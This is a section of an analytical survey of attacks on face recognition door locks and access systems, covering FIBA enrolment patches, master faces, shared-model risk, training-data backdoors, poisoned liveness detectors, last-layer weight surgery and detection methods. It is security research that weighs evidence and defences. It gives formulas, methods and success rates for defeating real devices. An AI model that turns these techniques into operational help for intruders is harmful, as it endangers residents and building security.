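All these attackers have to match a template made from a genuine picture. Some try to match as many templates as possible at once with "master faces", which *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) studies. An attacker who can influence the template itself has an easier job, because the system will then compare later visitors with a face the attacker chose.

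Face morphing is the best-known method. Software blends photographs of two or more people into one picture, which somebody then enrols. If the blend's embedding is close enough to each person's, any of them can get in. The attackers need one another's photographs in advance, and each extra face makes the blend look less like the others. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites a related method, in which one person enrols in a specially calculated disguise to let several known accomplices in. Its success rate fell almost to zero with ten accomplices.

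An attacker can also use unaltered photographs. Cole, Newman and Lin (2021), in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, considered websites that ask a new user for several photographs and train a small classifier to recognise them. When the team added four or five photographs of an attacker to a similar number of the user's, the classifier learned to accept both people under one name. The user's own face still worked, so the user noticed nothing. The attacker might add the photographs by breaking into the victim's home router and altering the upload.

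Cole and colleagues couldn't spot the contaminated accounts by measuring distances between embeddings, so they trained a separate detector, which was right more than 90% of the time. Their attack is five years old and concerned websites, but a lock that stores several pictures per resident might be vulnerable to a simpler version. If the lock accepts a match with any stored picture, a stranger whose photograph is filed under a resident's name can get in even if the model makes no mistakes.

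### The Facial Identity Backdoor Attack

Morphing and added photographs help only people whose faces the attackers already have. Chen and colleagues removed that restriction in 2024 with the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA). Someone with the right to enrol does so while wearing a patterned patch, and afterwards anyone wearing the same patch can get in as that person. The patch triggers a backdoor in the stored template, rather than one trained into the model's weights.

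The idea came from an experiment on which parts of a face matter. The team took 1,000 pairs of pictures of different people and covered the same area in both. Covering the eyes or nose made the two people's embeddings much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. If the same pattern covers the distinguishing part of every face, little remains to make the embeddings differ.

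With $v$ as the insider's picture, $x$ as pictures of strangers and $f$ as a recognition model, the main part of the calculation is

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[s\big(f(A(x,p)),\,f(A(v,p))\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the strangers. The patch appears on both sides of the comparison. In ordinary impersonation, it has to turn the attacker's face into the victim's bare face, whereas here it only has to dominate two faces that both wear it. Further terms penalise patterns that are hard to print, have visible edges or might alert a liveness detector.

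The team made patches with one model and tried them on that model and five others. They used five insiders and 500 pictures of other people for each set of photographs. On the model that had produced the patch, the attack always worked. On the other five, success depended strongly on the photographs that the team had used to make the patch:

| Photographs used to make the patch | Lowest success on the other five models | Highest |
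|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (high-resolution pictures of celebrities) | 92.23% | 99.98% |
| AgeDB (famous people) | 81.90% | 99.98% |
| CALFW (the same people at different ages) | 63.06% | 95.57% |
| LFW (faces from the internet) | 51.86% | 86.31% |

Without the patch, no more than about 1.5% of strangers matched the insider. The team also tried a conventional impersonation patch, made from the CelebA-HQ pictures. It succeeded between 0.2% and 85% of the time on the other five models.

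The next tests covered five commercial face recognition services. In the physical tests, five volunteers acted as insiders and another five wore printed copies of the patches, which gave 25 pairs per service. The insider's enrolment picture was either a digital image with the patch added or a photograph of the insider wearing it.

| Service | Digital pictures only | Printed patch, digital enrolment | Printed patch, photographed enrolment |
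|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| B | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| C | 99.6% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| D | 42.7% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| E | 18.6% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the two most resistant services may use more robust models or detect the attack. Service E's threshold probably also helped. In the digital test, the attackers scored 0.90 on average, just below the 0.93 the service required. A customer who lowered that threshold slightly to reduce complaints would let in many more attackers.

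The last test used three access control devices, all with liveness detection. The wearers could adjust the patch and had up to three tries. They got past one device in all 25 cases, another in 13 and the third in 5. (The paper gives the middle result as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%.) When they also wore an ordinary face mask, they got past all three devices every time, because the mask hid most of the face that the patch left uncovered. The devices' makers advertise that users can keep their masks on, a feature that made the attack much easier.

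These are small numbers. Even if the 25 cases had been independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 89%, and they weren't independent, because the same ten people supplied all of them. The paper also reports that changes in light and angle hardly weaken the attack, but the team made those changes in software, on photographs with the patch pasted in, so the result is little evidence of how well the attack would work in real conditions, such as on a porch at dusk.

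The natural remedy is a more robust model, and the team tried to train one. They repeatedly calculated a small disturbance that made different people's embeddings more alike, then trained the model to tell the people apart despite it. The attack weakened at first. As training went on, the model got worse at recognising ordinary faces, the attack grew stronger again, and accuracy eventually collapsed. This was one attempt on one model, so it doesn't rule out such training.

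FIBA's main limitation is that it needs an insider and an enrolment that nobody watches. The patch worked best over the eyes, and anyone who looked at the enrolment picture would probably ask about it. Chen and colleagues surveyed users, mostly young people around their university, and found that enrolment was rarely supervised. They also note that some systems let people upload a new picture from an app.

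An insider can already lend out a key fob or hold the door open. With FIBA, they could give or sell copies of the patch to any number of strangers without being there when the strangers use them. In a building that copies one list of residents to every panel, a single enrolment would work at all the entrances. The patch wouldn't work in another building, even one with the same model, unless somebody enrolled with it there too. The entry log would also show the insider entering at all hours, and deleting the insider's template would stop every copy of the patch from working.

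Chen and colleagues reported their findings to the affected companies, so the products may have changed since 2024. The 2025 and 2026 patch experiments described above tested attacks on recognition after an honest enrolment and didn't repeat FIBA on newer devices.

### Watching people enrol

Chen and colleagues recommend checking for picture quality, liveness and patches at enrolment, and asking for a second factor, such as a PIN, at the door. They also want devices to tell people to take their masks off. The second factor would help against nearly everything in this section, but it would take away the convenience people bought the system for.

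A member of staff who watches each enrolment can do much of this without special software. If they check who the person is, make sure nothing covers the face and take all the pictures on the spot, nobody can use a patch, a morphed upload or someone else's photographs. Police custody photographs are already taken under roughly these conditions, so FIBA is an unlikely way to corrupt a watchlist.

In an apartment block, enrolling 1,500 residents in person at five minutes each takes 125 hours, which somebody has to pay for. The work may have to be repeated whenever a new model makes the old templates useless. Managers will be tempted to accept uploaded photos instead. They could at least look at the photos, which would expose a patch over the eyes but probably not a good morph.

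Supervising enrolment doesn't help if the supervisor is the corrupt insider. It also doesn't stop an intruder who adds a face through the building's server, as Trend Micro's researchers did in 2020, because that person never stands in front of a camera to enrol.

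## Does a trick that works on one device work on every device with the same model?

Suppose someone buys a face recognition lock, spends a few weeks at home finding a pattern that fools it, and then tries the pattern on a neighbour's lock of the same make. Both locks run the same weights, so the same image gives the same embedding on both, and the attacker has also practised on the neighbour's model. How much that helps depends on the rest of the system.

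### What still differs from door to door

Two locks never capture quite the same image, because lenses, distances and lighting differ. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues displayed a computer-generated face on a laptop screen and photographed it with an iPhone and a Canon camera. One recognition model wrongly matched the Canon photograph with 18.8% of the enrolled people, but the iPhone photograph with only 8.9%. At the very loose threshold used in this test, ordinary strangers matched 10.8%, so the attack worked only with the Canon. The choice of camera made less difference in most other combinations of model and material.

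Owners and manufacturers may also set different thresholds, so a score that opens one lock can leave another shut.

Devices with the same model differ most in who has enrolled. A patch that makes a burglar look like Emma normally opens only the locks that store Emma's template, and there may be just one of those in the country, even if a million locks use the same model. Evasion should transfer better. A patch that hides a wanted person from one street camera should work fairly well on other cameras with the same model, because every police force searching for that person uses a template of the same face.

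### A thousand failures, or a million

Take a million locks, and suppose that a new trick has a probability of 0.001 of working on any one of them. The expected number of failures is 1,000 whether or not the locks share a model. Sharing changes how far the actual number may stray from 1,000. With $n$ locks, a failure probability $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the failures of any two locks, the standard deviation is

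$$\sigma=\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

If the locks fail independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 32, so the number of failures will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. If they all fail together, $\rho$ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 31,600, because 999 tricks out of 1,000 open no locks and the remaining one opens all million. Even a slight correlation of $\rho=0.01$ raises the standard deviation to about 3,160, a hundred times the figure for independent failures.

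A single household faces the same 1 in 1,000 risk in every case. The difference between the cases matters to the manufacturer, insurers and police, who could deal with 1,000 faulty locks but not a million in the same week.

Attackers can test tricks before using them, but the calculation treats each trick as a random draw. Someone who tests 1,000 unrelated tricks on their own lock has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. If all locks fail together, that trick also opens the other 999,999. If they fail independently, it is no more likely than any other trick to open a neighbour's lock. When attackers can practise, a shared model therefore raises the expected number of failures as well as how much that number varies.

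### Tricks that carry over to other models

Locks from different manufacturers can also fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when many organisations judge people with related systems. Its measure is the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For two locks that each fail 1 time in 1,000 and always fail together, this ratio is 1,000.

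In their experiments, systems built from the same training data reliably failed the same people more often than chance would predict. Building systems on the same general-purpose base model had mixed effects. Systems failed the same people more often when developers trained only a final layer on top of the base model than when they retrained the whole model. A lock maker that licenses a face model and barely adjusts it may therefore share more weaknesses with its competitors than one that retrains it thoroughly. But these experiments measured ordinary mistakes, not the unusual ones an attacker looks for.

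In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues generated faces to match as many people as possible on one model, then tried them on others. One face matched 33% of people on its own model and 20% on a model of a different design that had learned partly from the same photographs. On that second model, an ordinary stranger's face matched 3.3%. Another face matched 8.1% on its own model but only 0.4% on a model of the same design that had learned from different photographs. Shared training data seems to have mattered more than shared design, though not always. The first face also doubled the rate of false matches on a model that differed from its own in both design and training data.

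Other kinds of attack differ greatly in how well they transfer between models. The forehead patch and the FIBA patch both worked on models that their designers hadn't used, although FIBA's success rate varied widely. *Adv-TGD* (2026) reports that an impersonation method from 2019 succeeded 41% of the time on average against four models that the attacker couldn't study, with rates ranging from 13% to 64%. Unaltered pictures already matched in 4% of cases, which suggests a much looser threshold than a lock should have, so the method would presumably succeed less often on a real lock.

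*StyleAT* (2026) measures transfer as an attack's success rate on other models divided by its success rate on the targeted model, averaged over pairs of models. A value of 1 means that the attack works as well on other models as on the targeted one. The paper found that one of its two attacks transferred much better than the other, and that running the other for fewer steps, to fit it less closely to the targeted model, didn't help. How well a trick carries over therefore depends partly on the trick, so no single figure can describe how different two locks are.

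### Faces that match many people

The same impersonation could work across a whole fleet of devices if one face image matched many different people. Researchers call such an image a master face. It is an artificial version of the "wolves" described earlier, and the attacker needs no picture of anyone enrolled on the device.

Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, made early master faces with software that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Their program generated 22 faces, scored each by its similarity to the people in a photo collection, shifted the numbers toward those of the best-scoring faces, and repeated this 1,000 times. The whole process took less than a day on an ordinary PC.

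The best-known result came a year later from Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*. With $f$ as the recognition model, $\tau$ as the threshold and $y_1,\dots,y_M$ as pictures of $M$ people, they looked for the face

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\;\#\{\,i : s(f(x),f(y_i))\ge\tau\,\}$$

which is the face that matches the largest number of those people. They then removed the people it matched and searched again, until they had nine faces. Together the nine matched 44% of the people on two models and 64% on a third.

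The claim that fewer than ten faces can unlock over 40% of a population comes from testing nine faces on the same 5,749 people the team had used to make them. In a separate test, the best single face matched 17% to 22% of 1,711 people who had not been used to make it. Two of the models used a threshold with a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000, and the third used its developer's recommended setting.

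Even 17% is alarming, because an ordinary face should match only 0.1% of people. On one model, the best of many thousands of randomly generated faces matched 10% of the unused people. These older models evidently mapped many people to the same part of the embedding space. Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, later raised the coverage of nine images to between 57% and 58.5% on FaceNet, one of the same models, again measured on the people the images were made to match. They had full access to the model, and their nine images all looked like the same person to a casual observer.

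In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues tested the faces published by both earlier teams on six newer models. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, about the same as ordinary impostors would. The team also calculated that a master face could match only a negligible share of people if a model separated everyone perfectly. That calculation extrapolates from embeddings of at most ten numbers to embeddings of hundreds, and it assumes away the imperfect separation that an attacker would rely on.

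The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because Terhörst and colleagues tested older master faces on models they weren't designed for. They concluded that master faces might work only on the model used to make them. That limit doesn't protect a fleet of identical locks, since an attacker can buy one and make master faces for its model. The open question was whether newer models are vulnerable to master faces made for them.

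Paik and Hwang (2026) tested this in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*. They first looked for the points in the embedding space that lie close to as many people as possible, then reconstructed faces for those points. Shmelkin and colleagues tried the same order in 2021 and found nine points that covered 92% of people on one model. The images they made from those points barely worked, but reconstruction has improved since then.

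The table shows the share of 10,572 people who matched at least one of 30 master faces. Paik and Hwang made all 30 with one recent open model, then tested them on that model, three other open models and Amazon's commercial face comparison service.

| False match rate at the threshold | 30 ordinary faces (expected) | Same model | Three other open models | Amazon's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 15.3% | 8.6–11.8% | 5.0% |
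| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1.6–1.9% | 0.57% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.42% | 0.19–0.32% | 0.06% |

Newer models are much harder to attack than those of 2021. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, ten master faces matched 5% to 7% of people on the model used to make them. But at 1 in 10,000, master faces still matched about ten times as many people as ordinary impostors did, and they were more than half as successful on the other open models. That goes against the 2022 finding that master faces don't transfer between models. The percentages in the bottom row represent very few people (0.06% of 10,572 is six), so their exact values are unreliable.

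An attacker can match more people if the service sells access to the public. Paik and Hwang paid about $100 for similarity scores between pictures they chose, and used the scores to work out where the embeddings lie relative to one another. The faces they made for Amazon's service this way matched 1.04% of people at 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.57% for the faces made on the open model. They didn't attack anyone's deployed system.

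The chance that a set of master faces opens a door rises with the number of people enrolled. The earlier formula for a stranger at an apartment entrance gives this chance if the false match rate is replaced with the share of people the master faces match. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, ten master faces matched between 0.15% and 0.22% of people on the model used to make them. At the entrance with 1,500 residents, they would have a 90% to 96% chance of getting in, compared with 14% for ten ordinary strangers.

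For houses with four residents each, the same ten faces would open roughly 6,000 to 9,000 locks in a million, while ten ordinary faces would open about 400. Most locks would stay shut because different households enrol different people, even though every lock runs the same weights. A large apartment building loses most of that protection, because one of the ten faces nearly always matches somebody among 1,500 residents.

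These estimates are probably too high for real doors. Paik and Hwang compared digital images without showing them to a camera, so the reconstructed faces never had to get past liveness detection. The estimates would also hold only if the residents resembled the people in a collection of photographs from the web. If a lock allowed three attempts, an attacker could try only three of the ten faces. A guard might also notice a mismatch, because the reconstructed faces looked like white men but also matched women and people of other ethnicities.

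### Would a mix of models help?

Farmers who plant one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease, and a city might seem safer if its locks ran several different models. Suppose that a trick works on 60% of the devices with the model it targets and on 5% of all others. Among a million devices with one shared model, it exposes 600,000. With five equally common models it exposes

$$200{,}000\times 0.60+800{,}000\times 0.05=160{,}000$$

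Using five models instead of one cuts the number of exposed devices by almost three quarters. The calculation assumes that the attacker uses only one trick and that it transfers equally badly to the other four models. If the trick is an impersonation, the calculation also assumes that the 60% figure holds no matter who is enrolled on each device. The result is a count of exposed devices, not break-ins.

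The 5% figure is the weakest assumption. It corresponds to a transfer score of about 0.08, but the master faces kept 0.5 to 0.6 of their success on other open models at 1 in 10,000. With a score of 0.6, the trick would work on 36% of the other devices, and using five models would still leave 408,000 devices exposed. Models from five different brands may be much less varied than they appear if they were trained on the same photographs.

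An attacker can also prepare a separate trick for each model, which brings the number back to at least 600,000. In the earlier example, preparation took 200 hours and each door another two. Preparing for five models would take 1,000 hours. For a hundred doors, that raises the average time per door from four hours to twelve, which might put a gang off. For ten thousand doors, it raises the average only from 2.02 hours to 2.1. More simply, the gang could prepare only for the most common model and pick houses that have it, which they may be able to identify by the brand name on the lock.

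Research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, offers only limited support for using different models on different devices. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even without an attack or sudden shock and even if it is the most accurate choice for each member alone. But their main setting is employers competing for the same applicants, and the result is weak evidence about door locks because locks don't compete for visitors.

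Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the number of jobs is usually fixed, so a shared hiring algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. They accept that this argument fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because an applicant then has a better chance of being hired somewhere when firms use different algorithms.

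A face lock opens for any face that scores above a fixed threshold, and the person trying to get in may be a burglar. If a trick has an independent 1% chance of working on each of five models, it has a 4.9% chance of working on at least one of them, compared with 1% for a single shared model. Using several models makes it less likely that one trick opens every entrance in a city, but more likely that it opens at least one. A city worried about losing every entrance at once should therefore want several models, but they may help a burglar who needs only one open door.

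A shared model also has practical advantages. The manufacturer has only one model to test and repair, so it has the resources to do both well. If a city adds variety by putting a worse model on some doors, it protects everyone else at the expense of the people behind those doors.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one. In their hiring models, this can do at least as well as keeping the algorithms separate, though they doubt whether it is practical. Similarly, a lock could open only when two different models both accept the face. An attacker would then need a single image that fools both. The lock would need more computing power, and it would turn away residents whom either model failed to recognise. If every lock ran the same pair of models, all the locks would still share a weakness, though it would be harder to find.

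There seem to be no published tests of model diversity on a fleet of real devices, and no public count of how many locks, doorbells or entrance panels run the same open or licensed face model. In hiring, Bommasani and colleagues reported that about 700 companies used one supplier of screening software. For face recognition, Paik and Hwang note only that several deployed systems run on commercial services such as Amazon's or Tencent's, and that operators often disclose which one they use. Without market shares, nobody can tell whether a real city is closer to the example with one model or the one with five.

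## Can the shared model be tampered with before it reaches the devices?

The attacks described so far exploit mistakes that nobody put into the model on purpose. Someone who can alter the model before the manufacturer copies it can choose what mistakes it makes, and every device will then make them. Researchers have found several ways to do this, but a planted behaviour that works when the model is tested on a computer may not work on a device with a real camera and a liveness check.

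### From photographs to a finished lock

A face model is trained on photographs, often millions, each labelled with a name. People who post pictures online, the team that collects and labels them, and anyone who later hosts the collection can all influence what the model learns. In federated learning, the participating homes could too. Training takes a lot of computing power, which many developers rent from cloud companies, as Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues note in *From Detection to Correction* (2025). Whoever runs the training can change the pictures, the labels and the training method.

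The developer then licenses the model or puts it online. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) point out in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* that builders of new systems have good reason to download a public model and retrain only its last layer. An attacker can download the same model, alter it and upload it again as an improved version.

A lock maker needs a detection model, a liveness model and a recognition model, which may come from three suppliers. Staff who assemble the product could swap any of these models before release. After the locks ship, an update or faults in the device's memory can still change the weights.

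Chen and colleagues, who designed FIBA, consider poisoning the training data "far from feasible", because attackers usually don't know which system they face and can't access the data of an already trained model. This is a good argument when the attacker is a burglar who has picked a building, but it hardly applies to a dishonest supplier, or to someone who uploads an altered model and waits to see who installs it.

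### A trigger in the training pictures

The best-known way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means altering some of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a network to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. With only about 50 altered pictures, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

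That network picked names from a fixed list of people in its training data. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, note that most backdoor research has attacked such networks, although real products usually have to recognise people who weren't in the training data. An attacker who poisons a lock's model can't train it to identify anyone wearing the sunglasses as Emma, because the model has never seen Emma. Voth and colleagues did plant a backdoor in a model that can recognise people it wasn't trained on, but they had to control the training method as well as the data.

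Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, did it with the data alone. They took pictures of many different people and pasted the same pattern onto each:

$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\big(\alpha T+(1-\alpha)\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $T$ is the trigger, $M$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $\alpha$ is the trigger's opacity, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The team then relabelled all these pictures as one person from the training data. The pictures have little in common apart from the trigger, so the network learns to put any face with the trigger in the same small region of the embedding space.

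No customer's template lies in that region, so the backdoor grants no access by itself. As with FIBA, an insider must first enrol while wearing the trigger. The advantage over FIBA is that the trigger can be small. One patch covered less than 2% of the face image, whereas the FIBA patch worked best over the eyes.

When recognition models were tested on their own, different people wearing the trigger matched each other close to 100% of the time. On one of the five model designs, this still happened when the team altered only 0.05% of the training pictures. At 0.01%, the match rate fell to between 0.4% and 4.2%. The networks were trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so at the lower rate an altered picture appeared only about once in ten batches, and the learned response to the trigger apparently faded in between. In a collection of five million photographs, 0.05% is 2,500 pictures, all under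 one name. That is far more than 50, but it would not be difficult for whoever labels the pictures.

A buyer's acceptance test wouldn't reveal any of this, because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. The same model's accuracy on a standard test was 99.6% before the tampering and 99.5% after. At a stricter threshold, it rejected genuine users more often than its clean version did, but another poisoned model rejected them less often than its clean version did. A buyer couldn't have told the effects of tampering from ordinary variation between training runs.

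The team also tried to build a backdoor that needs no insider, using a trigger that matches many ordinary templates. Its success rate never exceeded 15.2% and was highest in the models that had learned least well. A version that worked well would be a far greater concern for a fleet than a backdoor that needs an insider, since the attacker could use it at doors where no insider had helped.

### Does the trigger get past the other checks?

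Most earlier studies tested one model at a time. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 complete systems from two detectors, two liveness models and five recognition models, and tampered with one model in each. They counted an attack as successful if two different people with the same trigger both got through and matched. The success rate is the product of three shares: faces that the detector finds, faces that the liveness model then accepts, and pairs that then match. For a small patch and a poisoned recognition model, it was

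$$0.990\times 0.205\times 0.978\approx 0.198$$

so a trigger that works almost perfectly in the recognition model gets through the whole system only a fifth of the time. The liveness check stops most of the rest, presumably because a face with a patch on it looks fake.

The team also tampered with the detector, using two methods from *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025), an earlier paper by Le Roux and three of the same colleagues. One makes the detector report a face where there is only a printed pattern. The other makes it report the eyes and mouth as if the head were tilted by 30 degrees, so the alignment step rotates the face incorrectly. The later models, which were not trained on such crooked faces, then make mistakes even though nobody has tampered with them. The table gives results for one of the 20 systems.

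| Model tampered with | Trigger | Liveness check accepts | Wearers then match | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (tilted face) | Faint stripes over the face | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector (tilted face) | Blue square on the face | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector (invented face) | Striped square | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness model | Faint stripes over the face | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
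| Liveness model | Glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Recognition model | Faint stripes over the face | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Recognition model | Small patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None (FIBA) | Patterned mask | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

Tampering with one model can therefore be enough, and the recognition model isn't always the best one to attack. But the highest figures come from stripes that the team drew over the whole face in software, and it is hard to see how anyone would wear those. With a patch, tampering with the recognition model worked no better than FIBA, which needs no tampering.

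An extra check on picture quality didn't reliably help. It cut the success rate of attacks using the stripes from about 70% to 30%, but the rate for attacks using the small patch rose from 20% to 51%.

The team ran few physical tests. The detector took the printed pattern for a face more than 95% of the time, so the pattern could serve as a key if the insider enrolled it instead of a face. With the printed trigger meant to tilt a face, the detector kept switching between right and wrong positions, and the team calculated no success rate.

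They also trained a recognition model to react to a beige sticky note held in the hand. The note always worked in digital pictures. With ten volunteers in front of a webcam, it worked about 70% of the time when both pictures came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. A change of light may explain the difference. The note also failed if the holder covered two of its sides or crossed it out with a pen. *Trembling triggers* (2020) had already warned that earlier successes used an identical trigger in training and in the attack. The 20% figure is the relevant one for a door, because an insider enrols on one day and the accomplices come on another.

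### A backdoor in the liveness check

A tampered liveness model could do more damage than a tampered recognition model, because the attacker might not need an insider. They could print a photograph of a resident, add the trigger and hold it up to the camera. The recognition model would correctly identify the resident, and the liveness model would classify the photograph as a live face. This might work at any door with the same liveness model, if the attacker had a picture of somebody who lives there.

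When tested alone, the liveness models that Le Roux and colleagues poisoned accepted at least 99.9% of fakes that carried the trigger. In the complete system described in the table, detection and alignment can distort the trigger, so the rate ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the trigger used. The team only measured whether two different people with the trigger matched each other. They didn't test the most worrying version of the attack, in which a resident's photograph with the trigger on it would match the resident's own template.

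In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) planted a backdoor in a liveness model without using a visible trigger. They chose one fake, a picture of a face on a screen, and used a neural network to hide its features in training pictures of living people. These pictures looked almost unchanged and kept their correct label, "live". The model learned to associate the hidden features with living faces, so it accepted the chosen fake.

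The best results required poisoning a large share of the training pictures. With half of the pictures of live faces replaced, one detector accepted the chosen fake every time, but its average error rate on ordinary tests rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, an increase a careful buyer might notice. The only fakes in that detector's training data were printed photographs, with none shown on a screen. Another detector also accepted the fake every time with 60% of the pictures replaced, and its error rate fell slightly. On a second set of videos, the attack succeeded at most 43% of the time, even with 80% replaced.

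Anyone who can replace half the live pictures has almost complete control over the training. The chosen fake also shows one particular person, so it could open only doors where that person is enrolled.

### Changing the last layer

An attacker who has the finished weights can tamper with the model without training pictures or a trigger. Weight surgery, a method from Zehavi and colleagues, changes only the last layer of the recognition model. This layer is a table of numbers $W$ that turns the network's internal values into the embedding.

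Pictures of one person produce arrows that lie close together, in a narrow cone. Let $v$ be an arrow of length 1 along the middle of that cone. The attacker replaces $W$ with

$$W'=(I-vv^{\mathsf T})\,W$$

where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing. The new layer removes from every embedding whatever part of it points along $v$. Suppose embeddings had three numbers and Emma's pictures were scattered around (1, 0, 0). Two of them might be (0.9, 0.4, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.4), which score 0.84. Without the first number, they become (0, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0, 0.4), which score 0, and the model takes them for different people. In an embedding of 512 numbers, almost everybody else's arrows are nearly at right angles to Emma's, so they lose very little.

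An attacker can make the model confuse two people by removing the direction in which their embeddings differ. If one person's pictures lie around (1, 0, 0) and another's around (0, 1, 0), both end up around (0.5, 0.5, 0). Together they form a wider cone than either person's pictures did before, so some pairs would still fail to match. Zehavi and colleagues correct for this by stretching the embedding space by a factor of about 1.4 along the middle of the new cone.

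The method was tested on two versions of FaceNet, an older public model. Each figure is based on 100 attacks on randomly chosen people. LFW is a standard test, and SLLFW is a harder one made with pairs of lookalikes.

| Model's training photographs | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after hiding one person | Hiding works | Accuracy after merging two people | Merging works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
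| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

The two people don't have to look alike. After the team merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, the model matched pictures of one to pictures of the other 98.47% of the time. Several attackers could also alter the same model without knowing of each other. When ten celebrities were hidden in one model, the hiding still worked at least 96% of the time for each, and accuracy on other people fell only to 98.87%.

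Merging works less well on SLLFW because the threshold there is stricter. A lock needs a much stricter threshold than either test uses, since even the best model in the table gave about one wrong answer in 150 pairs. Merging would therefore probably fail more often on a real lock than these figures suggest. Hiding should work better there, because two pictures of the hidden person are even less likely to be similar enough to reach the threshold.

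Liveness detection does not stop these attacks, because the people in front of the camera are showing their own living faces. The attacks can also work when everyone has enrolled honestly. As with patches, impersonation works in far fewer places than evasion. A merged pair helps one intruder at one resident's doors, while hiding could protect a wanted person from every police camera that runs the model.

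### Finding a backdoor and getting rid of it

One way to test a finished network is to search for a pattern that makes it give the wrong name. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, first calculate a raw pattern that pushes the network towards giving many clean pictures the same name. They then search a collection of hats, sunglasses, masks and similar objects for the one that most resembles the pattern.

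For 50 compromised networks, the method's top five guesses included an object of the same kind and colour as the trigger 74% of the time. The brute-force alternative, which pastes every object onto test pictures at many positions and sizes, did so 56% of the time. When the team added 101 irrelevant objects to the collection, the gap widened to 68% against 38%. For triggers that combined objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the figures were 20% and 0%.

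Those figures assume that the network has a backdoor. A buyer first has to find out whether it does, and the method was less reliable at this. In a test on ten clean and ten compromised networks, it caught nearly all the compromised ones but also flagged half the clean ones. If one model in a hundred were compromised, a buyer who tested a hundred would get about 50 false alarms and one correct one. Raj and colleagues suggest that some of the false alarms were accidental weaknesses, which a buyer might want to know about anyway.

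The method would miss weight surgery, which has no trigger. It also checks each name on a fixed list, and a lock's recognition model has no such list. Even on a network that has one, the method could not reliably identify a trigger unlike anything in the collection, such as a sticky note.

Wahida and colleagues check the pictures instead of the network. They asked five general-purpose AI models that can describe images, including 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whether a picture contained anything suspicious, such as a sticker or unnatural make-up, and took the majority answer. On 100 pictures from each of three collections, one of which didn't contain faces, this method found every altered picture. It also wrongly flagged between 1% and 6% of the clean ones, so its accuracy was 95% to 99%, although the paper's summary gives 100%. At an entrance with 3,000 arrivals a day, a 6%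 rate would mean about 180 false alarms daily.

The paper also describes a way to cancel the trigger in a flagged picture by adjusting the picture until a classifier trained on clean data gives the right name. This requires already knowing the right name, which a system at a door doesn't have until it has identified the person.

Screening pictures makes most sense for a developer who still has the training data. A lock maker that has bought only the weights has no training pictures to screen, although it could check the pictures that people enrol with. The method would miss weight surgery, which doesn't alter any pictures. Wahida and colleagues didn't test it on the nearly invisible changes that Iwamatsu and colleagues made.

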